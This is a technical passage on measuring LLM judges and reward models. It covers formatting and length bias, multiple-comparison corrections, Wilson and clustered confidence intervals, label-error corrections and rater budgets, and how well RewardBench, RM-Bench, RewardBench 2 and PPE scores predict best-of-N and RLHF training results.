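Soumik compared several prompting methods with a plain prompt on MT-Bench, measuring agreement with human labels. With 20 comparisons, one would expect about one to pass the usual 5% significance threshold by luck. The Holm-Bonferroni correction guards against this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The paper gives the number of gains that survive as two in some places and three in others. Its p-values support three:

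| Judge | Method | Agreement before | Agreement after | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Combined | 58.0% | 69.5% | 11.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Combined | 63.5% | 71.0% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Step-by-step reasoning | 58.0% | 65.2% | 7.3 points |

The combined method has the judge reason step by step and score the responses on five criteria, repeats the comparison with the order swapped, and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. On LLMBar, step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%, a gain that also remains significant after correction.

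Agreement can rise without the bias falling. The combined method gave Claude its largest gain on MT-Bench, but Claude's style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone produced a smaller gain on MT-Bench but reduced the style bias to 0.49. A developer worried mainly about formatting should therefore measure its effect directly.

### When a cue may be a real merit

A longer answer can be more complete, and headings can make instructions easier to follow. A judge that changes its verdict when a response gains length or headings may be responding to a real improvement, and it would then be wrong to count the change as bias.

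One answer is to test whether the judge can tell useful length from padding. Soumik added 25 truncation pairs, each with a complete answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude had shown no preference for padding, and this result rules out the explanation that they simply prefer short answers. It doesn't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro can tell useful length from padding, because a judge that always picks the longer response would also score 100% on truncation pairs and favor padded answers.

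Matching the content answers the objection only if the rewrite leaves the content unchanged. Zheng and colleagues had already pointed out that it is hard to rewrite a response in another model's style without changing its quality. In one JudgeBiasBench example, a user writes "I want to argue with you", and the better response agrees and asks for a topic. When the rewriting model added formatting to the worse response, it produced a well-organized guide to arguing that was perhaps more useful than the response labeled better. The filter caught this pair but may have missed others. In the human check, the better response stayed better in 14 of 16 formatting pairs, the lowest share for any cue. Some of the 20% to 22% BSR that Claude and Skywork show for formatting could therefore come from pairs whose labels are no longer correct.

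In that check, Zhou and colleagues also told the annotators that the added feature was never a reason to prefer a response, so their answers can't show whether formatting helps a reader. Soumik's check is more relevant. Two people compared Markdown and plain versions in 30 pairs, and on average they preferred Markdown 57% of the time. Four of the judges preferred it on 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o preferred it on 53%. The human rate is uncertain with so few people and pairs, but the true rate would have to be far above 57% to match the judges with the highest rates.

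A tester can learn more from labels collected for a specific task. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a judge that switches to a wrong solution because of its formatting has made an error. For advice or a report, a tester can show versions with and without headings to people who would use them and ask whether the headings help. The result may not apply to another task, since headings that help in a repair manual would probably spoil a story. People's choices can also reflect the same bias, as with the AlpacaFarm workers who preferred longer responses. Where there is no answer key, a tester can show that a judge gives formatting more weight than readers do, but not how much weight it should get.

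Source and date labels raise a similar problem. If true, the label "written by an expert" would be some evidence that a factual answer is correct, so a judge that can't check the facts has a reason to use it. A tester who wants verdicts based only on the text should remove such labels from the prompt rather than rely on the judge to ignore them.

### Google's advice on auditing judges

In October 2026 Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarizes it in three parts. Teams should first run a judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest that the scoring instructions are ambiguous. This test would not detect a stable preference for formatting.

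Second, teams should compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, because a lenient judge can look accurate on a test set where most outputs are good. A common choice is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues found that kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement on MT-Bench for every judge they tested.

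Third, Google recommends using several judges. Each can score a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, so that good formatting is less likely to raise the score for accuracy. Teams should also run at least two different models on the same output and look for disagreements. But models from different companies can share a bias. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both strongly favored Markdown in Soumik's test.

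## How precise a category score is

Dividing a benchmark into categories can reveal a failure that doesn't show in the overall score, but each category has fewer pairs than the full benchmark, so its score is less certain. A judge's accuracy on 47 pairs is an estimate of how often it would be right on other pairs built the same way.

### Standard errors and Wilson intervals

If a judge is right on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of that accuracy is

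$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 0.7 points for a judge that scores 80% across all 2,985 pairs in RewardBench's four main categories. If the benchmark had 23 subsets of equal size, the standard error in each would be $\sqrt{23}$ times as large, or 3.5 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error next to every score and using $\hat p \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$ as a 95% confidence interval. This works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small subsets. If a judge gets all 28 pairs in RewardBench's smallest subset right, its standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the method on simulated data with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5%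 of the time.

They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{n\hat p + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2/4}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For the judge with 28 right out of 28, it runs from 88% to 100%. Here it is for three of the subsets on which Starling-RM-34B's results varied so much:

| Subset | Right | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% Wilson interval |
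|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTOut | 36 of 47 | 76.6% | 6.2 points | 62.8% to 86.4% |
| GPTInst | 36 of 92 | 39.1% | 5.1 points | 29.8% to 49.3% |
| Neighbor | 42 of 134 | 31.3% | 4.0 points | 24.1% to 39.6% |

Starling's interval on GPTOut is wide enough that it could be a mediocre judge or a good one there. Its interval on Neighbor is entirely well below 50%, so that result is much clearer.

### Comparing two judges

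Suppose a tester wants to detect a difference of $\delta$ between two judges, and runs each on its own set of $n$ pairs. Miller's sample-size formula then becomes

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \, \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{\delta^2}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the judges' true accuracies. With the usual 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the first factor is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, or about 7.85. For a 5-point difference near 75% accuracy, $n$ is $7.85 \times 0.375 / 0.0025$, or about 1,180 pairs for each judge. RewardBench's largest subset outside Prior Sets has 447. With 134 pairs per judge, the smallest difference a tester could reliably detect is about 15 points, and with 47 it is about 25.

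Testing both judges on the same pairs helps a lot, because pairs that are easy or hard for one judge tend to be easy or hard for the other. Suppose two judges each see the same 200 pairs, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 138 | 18 |
| **A wrong** | 6 | 38 |

Judge A scores 78% and judge B 72% on the same 200 pairs. If the scores came from separate sets of pairs, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 16% of the time between equally good judges. McNemar's test leaves out the 176 pairs on which the judges did equally well and uses only the other 24, of which A won 18 and B won 6. If the judges were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of these 24 pairs, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 2.3% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that A is better.

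The number of pairs needed therefore depends on how often exactly one judge is right. If that share is $s$,

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{s - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the judges' errors are unrelated, $s$ is about 37.5% near 75% accuracy, and detecting a 5-point difference again takes about 1,180 shared pairs. If $s$ is 20%, about 620 are enough.

This calculation requires each judge's verdict on each pair, because the overlap between two judges' errors can't be calculated from their published percentages. Lambert and colleagues released the scores for individual responses, so anyone can run paired tests on RewardBench. The Python library *evalci* (2026) runs such tests on the output of common evaluation software.

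Running a judge several times on the same pairs is a poor substitute for testing it on more pairs. Miller splits the variance of a score into variance from the choice of questions and variance from randomness in the answers. Repeated runs reduce only the variance from randomness, which is about 5% of the total for judges whose repeated votes are as strongly correlated as the Qwen3 models' were on LLMBar.

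### The worst of many categories

A 95% interval misses the true accuracy about one time in twenty. With 23 independent subsets, the chance that at least one interval misses is $1 - 0.95^{23}$, or 69%.

Sampling error makes the lowest-scoring category look worse than it is. If a judge had a true accuracy of 80% on each of 23 subsets of 47 pairs, its lowest subset score would average just under 70%. A reader could easily invent a reason for this apparent weakness, but the judge would score about 80% on new pairs from the same subset.

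The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. For 23 subsets, this means replacing 1.96 in the Wilson formula with about 3.07. Starling's interval on Neighbor widens to between 21% and 45%, still entirely below chance. Its interval on GPTInst widens to between 25% and 55%, so that result is no longer good evidence that Starling does worse than guessing. The less strict Holm-Bonferroni correction, which Soumik used to compare debiasing methods, leads to the same conclusions for both subsets.

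The correction is for testers who look through the whole table for low scores. A tester who chose one subset in advance, because of a specific worry, doesn't need to correct for the other 22.

#### Partial pooling

A correction widens the intervals but leaves the estimates where they are. Partial pooling moves the estimates too, by pulling each category's accuracy toward the overall accuracy, and it pulls small categories the most. One version assumes that the true category accuracies follow a beta distribution around the overall accuracy $A$. Bowyer and colleagues use this model to find an interval for the overall accuracy when questions come in groups. If $A$ and the concentration $d$ are known, the same model gives an estimate for category $k$:

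$$\tilde A_k = \frac{x_k + dA}{n_k + d}$$

Here $x_k$ is the number of pairs the judge got right out of $n_k$. This is equivalent to adding $d$ imaginary pairs to every category and assuming that the judge has its overall accuracy on them. A small $d$ means that accuracy varies widely between categories, so the overall accuracy is a poor estimate of the accuracy in any one of them.

With $A = 80\%$ and $d = 20$, a judge that gets 17 of 28 pairs right in one category (60.7%) has a pooled estimate of 68.8%. If it gets 271 of 447 right in another (60.6%), the pooled estimate is 61.5%. The raw scores are almost identical, but the one from 28 pairs is much more likely to be low by chance.

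The tester estimates $d$ from how much the category scores vary beyond what chance would produce. Starling's six Chat Hard subsets vary so much that $d$ is only about 2.4. Pooling them toward their average of 63% raises the Neighbor score only from 31.3% to 31.9%, so Starling still fails on that subset.

Pooling is risky when a small category differs from the others. There is little reason to expect accuracy on dangerous requests to resemble accuracy on casual chat, and pulling the dangerous-request estimate toward the casual-chat one could hide a serious failure. Pooling makes more sense for categories that test similar things. For a category with a required minimum score, a developer should also look at the unpooled interval.

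### Pairs that share a prompt

All of these formulas assume that the pairs are independent, but in many benchmarks they aren't. RewardBench's 984 code pairs come from 164 problems, each in six programming languages. A judge that gets a problem wrong in Python will probably get it wrong in Java too, so six versions of one problem provide less information than six different problems.

If each prompt supplies $m$ pairs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a judge's results on two pairs with the same prompt, the true standard error is approximately

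$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

When $\rho = 1$, the 984 code pairs are worth only 164 independent pairs, but the real $\rho$ is probably lower. In Miller's figures for MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, an Anthropic model's clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.28. At that $\rho$, RewardBench's code pairs would be worth about 410 independent pairs. This is only a rough guide, because MGSM tests solving problems rather than judging solutions.

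RM-Bench's nine comparisons per prompt reuse the same six responses. Its Hard score in Chat comes from 549 comparisons on 183 prompts. Skywork's score there is 33.9%, with a 95% margin of about 4 points either way if the comparisons are treated as independent. If the three Hard comparisons for each prompt always had the same outcome, the margin would be about 7 points.

A tester can avoid estimating $\rho$ by resampling prompts, a method called the cluster bootstrap. For RM-Bench's Chat domain, the tester draws 183 prompts at random from the original 183, with repeats allowed, and includes all of a prompt's comparisons each time it is drawn. The tester then recalculates the score and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores is the interval. To compare two judges, the tester uses the same draws for both and records the difference in their scores each time.

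*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way because it asks each one in several paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical LLM evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling, were too narrow on small datasets, and that for small sets of grouped questions only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals.

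### Wrong gold labels

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which pairs ended up in the test. It doesn't account for wrong gold labels, and adding more pairs with the same share of wrong labels doesn't reduce the error they cause.

Let $a$ be the judge's true accuracy and $e$ the share of wrong labels. With two responses and no ties, the judge's verdict matches the label when both are right, or when both are wrong. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the label errors, these have probabilities $a(1-e)$ and $(1-a)e$, so

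$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

A judge with a true accuracy of 90% would score $0.855 + 0.005$, or 86%, on a benchmark with 5% wrong labels. A perfect judge would score 95%. Solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - e}{1 - 2e}$$

Two experts agreed on 95% of the 60 LLMBar adversarial pairs they checked. If they made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong on about 2.6% of pairs. If the gold labels have the same error rate, Gemini-3-Flash's measured accuracy of 88.7% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 91%. This error rate is very uncertain because it is estimated from only 60 pairs.

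Random label errors pull every score toward 50%, so they can't explain a score well below chance unless most of the labels are wrong. Correcting for them would put Starling's accuracy on Neighbor slightly below 31.3%. They also multiply the difference between two judges by $1 - 2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of wrong labels. With 20% wrong labels, a true gap of 5 points appears as 3, and detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many pairs as with correct labels.

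The assumption that the errors are unrelated is doubtful when LLMs supply the labels, as they do for factuality in RewardBench 2. If a judge makes the same mistakes as those LLMs, the formula can adjust the judge's score in the wrong direction.

### More pairs or more raters

Having several people label each pair reduces label errors, but the same money could pay for labels on more pairs. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*, using simulations based on data in which several people had labeled each item, for example as toxic or not.

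The simulation gives each item its own probabilities for the possible labels. Human raters and model A draw their labels from those probabilities, while model B draws from the same probabilities with noise added, so A is better by design. The researchers tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and measured how reliably each combination distinguished A from B.

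The best combination depended on the measure. Accuracy compares a model's most common label with the raters' most common label. Total variation compares the full spread of labels, so it treats a 51–49 split differently from a 90–10 split. For one level of noise, the table shows the smallest budget tested that distinguished the models at the 5% level and the number of raters per item that worked best with that budget.

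| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Raters per item | Total variation: budget | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets. In one set of simulations on the toxicity data, with 2,500 ratings in total, model A came out ahead on accuracy in 86% of runs with one rater per item, 65% with ten, and 23% with 250, which left only ten items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarizes the study as showing that the usual one to five raters are often too few. This is true for measures of the range of opinion, but not for accuracy in most of these simulations.

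Pairwise accuracy is a measure of the first kind, and the label-error formula also implies that one rater per pair is the better choice for finding out which judge is more accurate. Suppose a tester can collect 600 ratings, each rater is wrong 10% of the time, and exactly one of two judges is right on 20% of pairs. With one rater on each of 600 pairs, a true 5-point accuracy gap appears as 4 points, with a standard error of 1.8 points. With three independent raters on each of 200 pairs, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, so the gap appears as 4.7 points, but the standard error rises to 3.2 points.

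Using one rater per pair is worse for estimating a judge's accuracy. A judge with a true accuracy of 80% would appear to score 74% with one rater per pair and 78% with three. Extra raters also make more sense when the pairs take a lot of work to build, as LLMBar's hand-written ones did.

Pandita and colleagues didn't test their recommendations on newly collected data. Their models also give as many labels per item as the human raters do, whereas a judge often gives only one. The later *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) takes into account that a rater who is strict on one item is often strict on others. For one measure, this raised the best number of raters per item on DICES from 40 to 100.

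### Separating the judge from the item

A low category score can mean that the judge is weak or that the pairs are hard. Psychometrics, the field that designs and analyzes educational and psychological tests, has models that estimate both at once. The simplest is the Rasch model, in which the probability of a right answer is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ the question's difficulty. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, apply an extended version to judges that grade on a scale. Their data are 1,600 news summaries from SummEval, which eight people had rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They had 17 open-weight LLMs with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters rate the same summaries, and fitted the model separately to people and LLMs:

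$$\log \frac{P(\text{rating} = c+1)}{P(\text{rating} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Now $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score high on dimension $d$, and $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to move from rating $c$ to the next. If $\theta_i = 1.0$, $\rho_r = 0.5$, $\delta_d = 0.2$ and $\tau_c = 0$, the right side is 0.3, and the higher rating is about 1.35 times as likely as the lower one.

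The fitted model predicts a rating for every combination of rater, summary and dimension. Cong and colleagues call a summary "hard" on a dimension when the actual ratings are, on average, far from the predicted ones. A bad summary isn't hard in this sense if everyone gives it the low rating the model predicts.

People and LLMs partly agreed on which summaries were good (rank correlation 0.37) but hardly agreed on which cases were hard (0.09). With only the three expert raters and the seven LLMs of at least 7 billion parameters, the quality correlation rose to 0.69, but the hardness correlation stayed at 0.09. The weak agreement on hardness is probably due in part to noise, because each case's hardness for people is calculated from eight ratings, or only three in the expert version.

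Noise is a less likely explanation for the differences between dimensions. The researchers counted a case as hard if its difficulty was above the median for its group of raters. On consistency with the source article, 74.7% of cases were hard for LLMs and 50.8% for people. On coherence, 34.8% were hard for LLMs and 57.3% for people. So pairs that people find easy to label may not be easy for a judge, and the mismatch depends on the category. These judges were small, and the results may not hold for the best current models.

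*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model to measure how stable a judge is when typos, line breaks or synonyms are added to its prompt. None of the seven judges tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, was acceptably consistent on every criterion. GPT-4o met both of the paper's standards on three of SummEval's four criteria, and GPT-4o-mini on two. On a set of dialogues, more detailed instructions generally made ratings more stable across prompts, and moving from a 3-point to a 5-point scale made it easier to tell good responses from bad ones. A 7-point scale did not consistently improve this further.

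## Whether category scores predict results in use

Developers test a judge to predict how well it will work before paying for the training run or evaluation that depends on it. They usually measure its accuracy on a fixed set of preferences, but *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out that whether this accuracy predicts performance was still an open question. Several studies have compared accuracy with performance directly, and the link is much stronger for some uses than for others.

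### Ranking, selection and training

A judge that ranks finished chatbots compares their answers to many prompts and ranks them by total wins. Suppose chatbot A gives the better answer to 60% of prompts, and the judge is right on 65% of pairs regardless of which chatbot's answer is better. A then wins $0.6 \times 0.65 + 0.4 \times 0.35$, or 53%, of the comparisons, so with enough prompts the judge will rank A first. Random errors cancel out, but errors that always favor the same chatbot don't.

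*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on answers by 20 chatbots. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with 56.6% of the votes, the lowest of 29 scorers, but its ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, the fifth highest. A baseline that scores answers by length was more accurate (59.8%), but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.34. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a scorer for individual responses and rank correlation to choose one for comparing chatbots.

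In best-of-N selection, all the responses come from one model and only the top score matters, so rare mistakes matter more than they do in pairwise tests. Suppose one response in 100 has a flaw that always makes the judge score it above responses without the flaw. A random pair contains such a response only 2% of the time, so the flaw barely lowers pairwise accuracy. But a set of 32 responses contains at least one 27.5% of the time, and the judge will then pick a flawed response.

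Training goes further because the policy changes which responses it writes. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The policy that best balances the score against the penalty is

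$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one response scores one point above another, full optimization with $\beta = 0.05$ multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A test set sampled from the starting policy would probably not include a one-in-a-million response, but full optimization could make it the usual answer. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how far training moves the policy.

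### Which scoring errors affect training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze what happens on the way. In the simplest version of their model, each response $y$ has its own logit $z_y$ (the number that determines its probability), which changes during training at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi_t(y)\,\big[r(y) - V_t\big]$$

where $\pi_t(y)$ is the response's current probability and $V_t$ is the average score of the policy's responses. If the reward model overrates a bad response but still scores it below average, training pushes the policy away from it anyway. An error on a very improbable response also has little effect at first, because $\pi_t(y)$ is tiny.

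Shang and colleagues prove that errors barely change the trained policy if they occur only on sufficiently improbable responses. However, the maximum probability these responses can have under the proof shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee is much weaker for long runs. The proof also assumes a simplified policy and exact updates.

Some reward model errors help training. In one simulation, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the best one, training on the true rewards makes the mediocre response dominant and then stalls. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. An accuracy test would count this as an error because the reward model doesn't prefer the mediocre response to the bad ones.

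Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training four small language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. They also devised a version of accuracy that does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every worse response scores below the policy's average. This version usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

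### RM-Bench's correlation experiment

RM-Bench, which tests correct and incorrect answers in every combination of three styles, reports a more encouraging main result from a much smaller experiment. Liu and colleagues took four Tulu 2.5 reward models, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset, and the four policies trained against them with PPO, using the same data and settings. They compared the reward models' scores with the policies' results on six tests, two each for mathematics and reasoning, code, and safety.

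The correlation between RM-Bench scores and training results was 0.55 ($p = 0.07$), compared with 0.21 ($p = 0.51$) for RewardBench scores. RM-Bench's correlation isn't significant at the usual 5% level, although the abstract calls it strong. The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, one for each reward model in each of three domains. Three results from the same reward model aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Even if the 12 points were independent, the 95% interval around 0.55 would run from about −0.03 to 0.85. The experiment therefore can't establish that RM-Bench predicts training results better than RewardBench does.

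Liu and colleagues used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code. They argue that code answers usually share a Markdown style, so a policy rarely has to choose between styles. That is plausible, but using Hard accuracy throughout would have been equally defensible, and they don't report the correlation it gives. With only four reward models, a different choice for one domain could change the correlation a lot.

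Liu and colleagues also tested style bias in chat directly. Reward models with higher Hard accuracy in Chat produced policies whose scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic chat benchmark, held up better after a correction for length and Markdown. This fits the claim that resistance to style bias carries over to the policy, but the comparison again covers only four models. They caution that the correlations may not hold for other base models, algorithms or settings.

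### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested many more reward models on RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts in six categories. Five of the categories use the one-in-four format, where chance accuracy is 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real chatbot users. Malik and colleagues also checked for overlap with 20 common tests of language models, since shared prompts could inflate the correlation between the benchmark and those tests.

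The last column of the table gives the best score in each category in the June 2025 version of the paper.

| Category | Prompts | Prompt source | How the researchers set the labels | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Users | Two LLMs agree on accuracy | 82.9 (GPT-4.1) |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Users, plus an added constraint | Programs check the constraint | 55.3 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
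| Math | 183 | Users | Majority vote of models, then a manual check | 81.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, a dataset on when to refuse | LLM with written criteria; half checked by hand | 96.9 (Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2) |
| Focus | 495 | Users | Wrong responses answer an altered prompt | 97.6 (URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B) |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers | Manual check | 88.3 (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2) |

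The later 2025 list already has higher scores for precise instructions (66.3) and mathematics (89.8), and judges released in 2026 may well score higher still.

Ties has prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between the lowest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored wrong one is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.5 for green and 1.0 for brown would pass both tests. If red scored 6.0 instead, the reward model would fail the second test, because the gap between red and green (3.5) would be larger than the gap between green and brown (1.5).

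The roughly 20-point drop from RewardBench varied between models. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks were less closely related for existing reward models than for ones they trained themselves. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to RewardBench. If so, a high RewardBench score partly reflects familiarity with the kind of pairs it uses.

#### Best-of-N results

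Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a chat model not yet trained on preferences, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests covering mathematics, code, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. They then used 113 reward models to choose among the responses. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it chose.

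Factuality was the best single predictor. Math was especially good at predicting results on mathematics and code, while Focus and Ties correlated more weakly with results. Malik and colleagues explain that none of the seven tests directly measures the skills that these two categories test, so the weaker correlations don't mean the categories are useless.

The 0.87 may not carry over to stronger policies. The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak model to write the responses. When they tried stronger models, more of the 16 responses were correct, which left the reward models less to choose between. The results on different tests also no longer correlated.

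#### Training results

They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows six of the runs. Its last two columns average different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable with each other.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
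| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, with preferences flipped | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score was the best of the 17 at selecting responses, but training with it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to its base model. The policy came from the Tulu line, while the reward model was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, and all three reward models with that mismatch did poorly. Reward models trained only on Skywork data also helped less, probably because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The gap remained when the researchers repeated runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

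Without either mismatch, nine reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Benchmark scores could therefore be used to identify very bad reward models but not to rank the decent ones. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline. A reward model with an exploitable weakness could look fine if the policy improved before learning to exploit it.

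They conclude that developers should apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's base model rather than download the top model.

### PPE and RMB

Of the benchmarks here, PPE comes closest to testing what people think of the trained policy. Besides the Chatbot Arena votes, it has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. As in JudgeBench, a single model wrote all the responses to a given prompt, and PPE has 32 per prompt.

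To see which scores predict results in use, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring response with a lower-ranked one, then used DPO to train Llama to prefer the first. They put the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where 12,190 blind votes determined their scores. The best model, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama model. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original.

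Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations of reward models and the scores of the policies trained with them. Accuracy on individual votes predicted training results best, while rank correlation, though useful for comparing chatbots, had almost no relation to those results. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 chatbots very well, but the policy trained with it was one of four that scored below the untrained model.

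Among the tests with checkable answers, mathematics predicted the votes best. The published accuracies and Arena scores of the nine models give these correlations:

| Accuracy on | Correlation with the policy's Arena score |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.75 |
| All human votes | 0.71 |
| College-level knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.49 |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 0.41 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.16 |
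| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.15 |
| Votes won by the shorter response | −0.36 |

With nine reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the two highest correlations do, and the difference between them isn't meaningful. The result for all votes also depends heavily on two models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which several of PPE's designers helped develop. Without these models, the correlation for all votes falls from 0.71 to 0.28, and the correlation for mathematics falls to 0.58.

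Another reason for caution is that the test votes, the final votes and most of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena. A reward model that matches the tastes of Arena voters should do well in this experiment, but those tastes may differ from what another developer's users want. DPO also trained the policies on responses sampled before training began, so they had less opportunity than a PPO policy to discover new responses that exploit the reward model.

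RMB, another benchmark from 2024, also uses prompts from real users and includes items with more than two responses. According to Malik and colleagues, the RMB paper analyzes results from best-of-N selection. That makes the benchmark more relevant to choosing a judge for selecting responses than for training.

### Are adversarial pairs too rare to matter?

The argument for adversarial subsets is that optimization exploits weaknesses. If a reward model overvalues confident nonsense, a policy can learn to write it, even if an ordinary test set has hardly any. Frick and colleagues found some support for this in PPE. When they scored each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average, the correlation with Arena scores rose from 0.77 to as much as 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. However, with nine reward models, a rise this small could easily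 be luck. Their categories were also ordinary ones, such as coding and easy prompts, not adversarial subsets.

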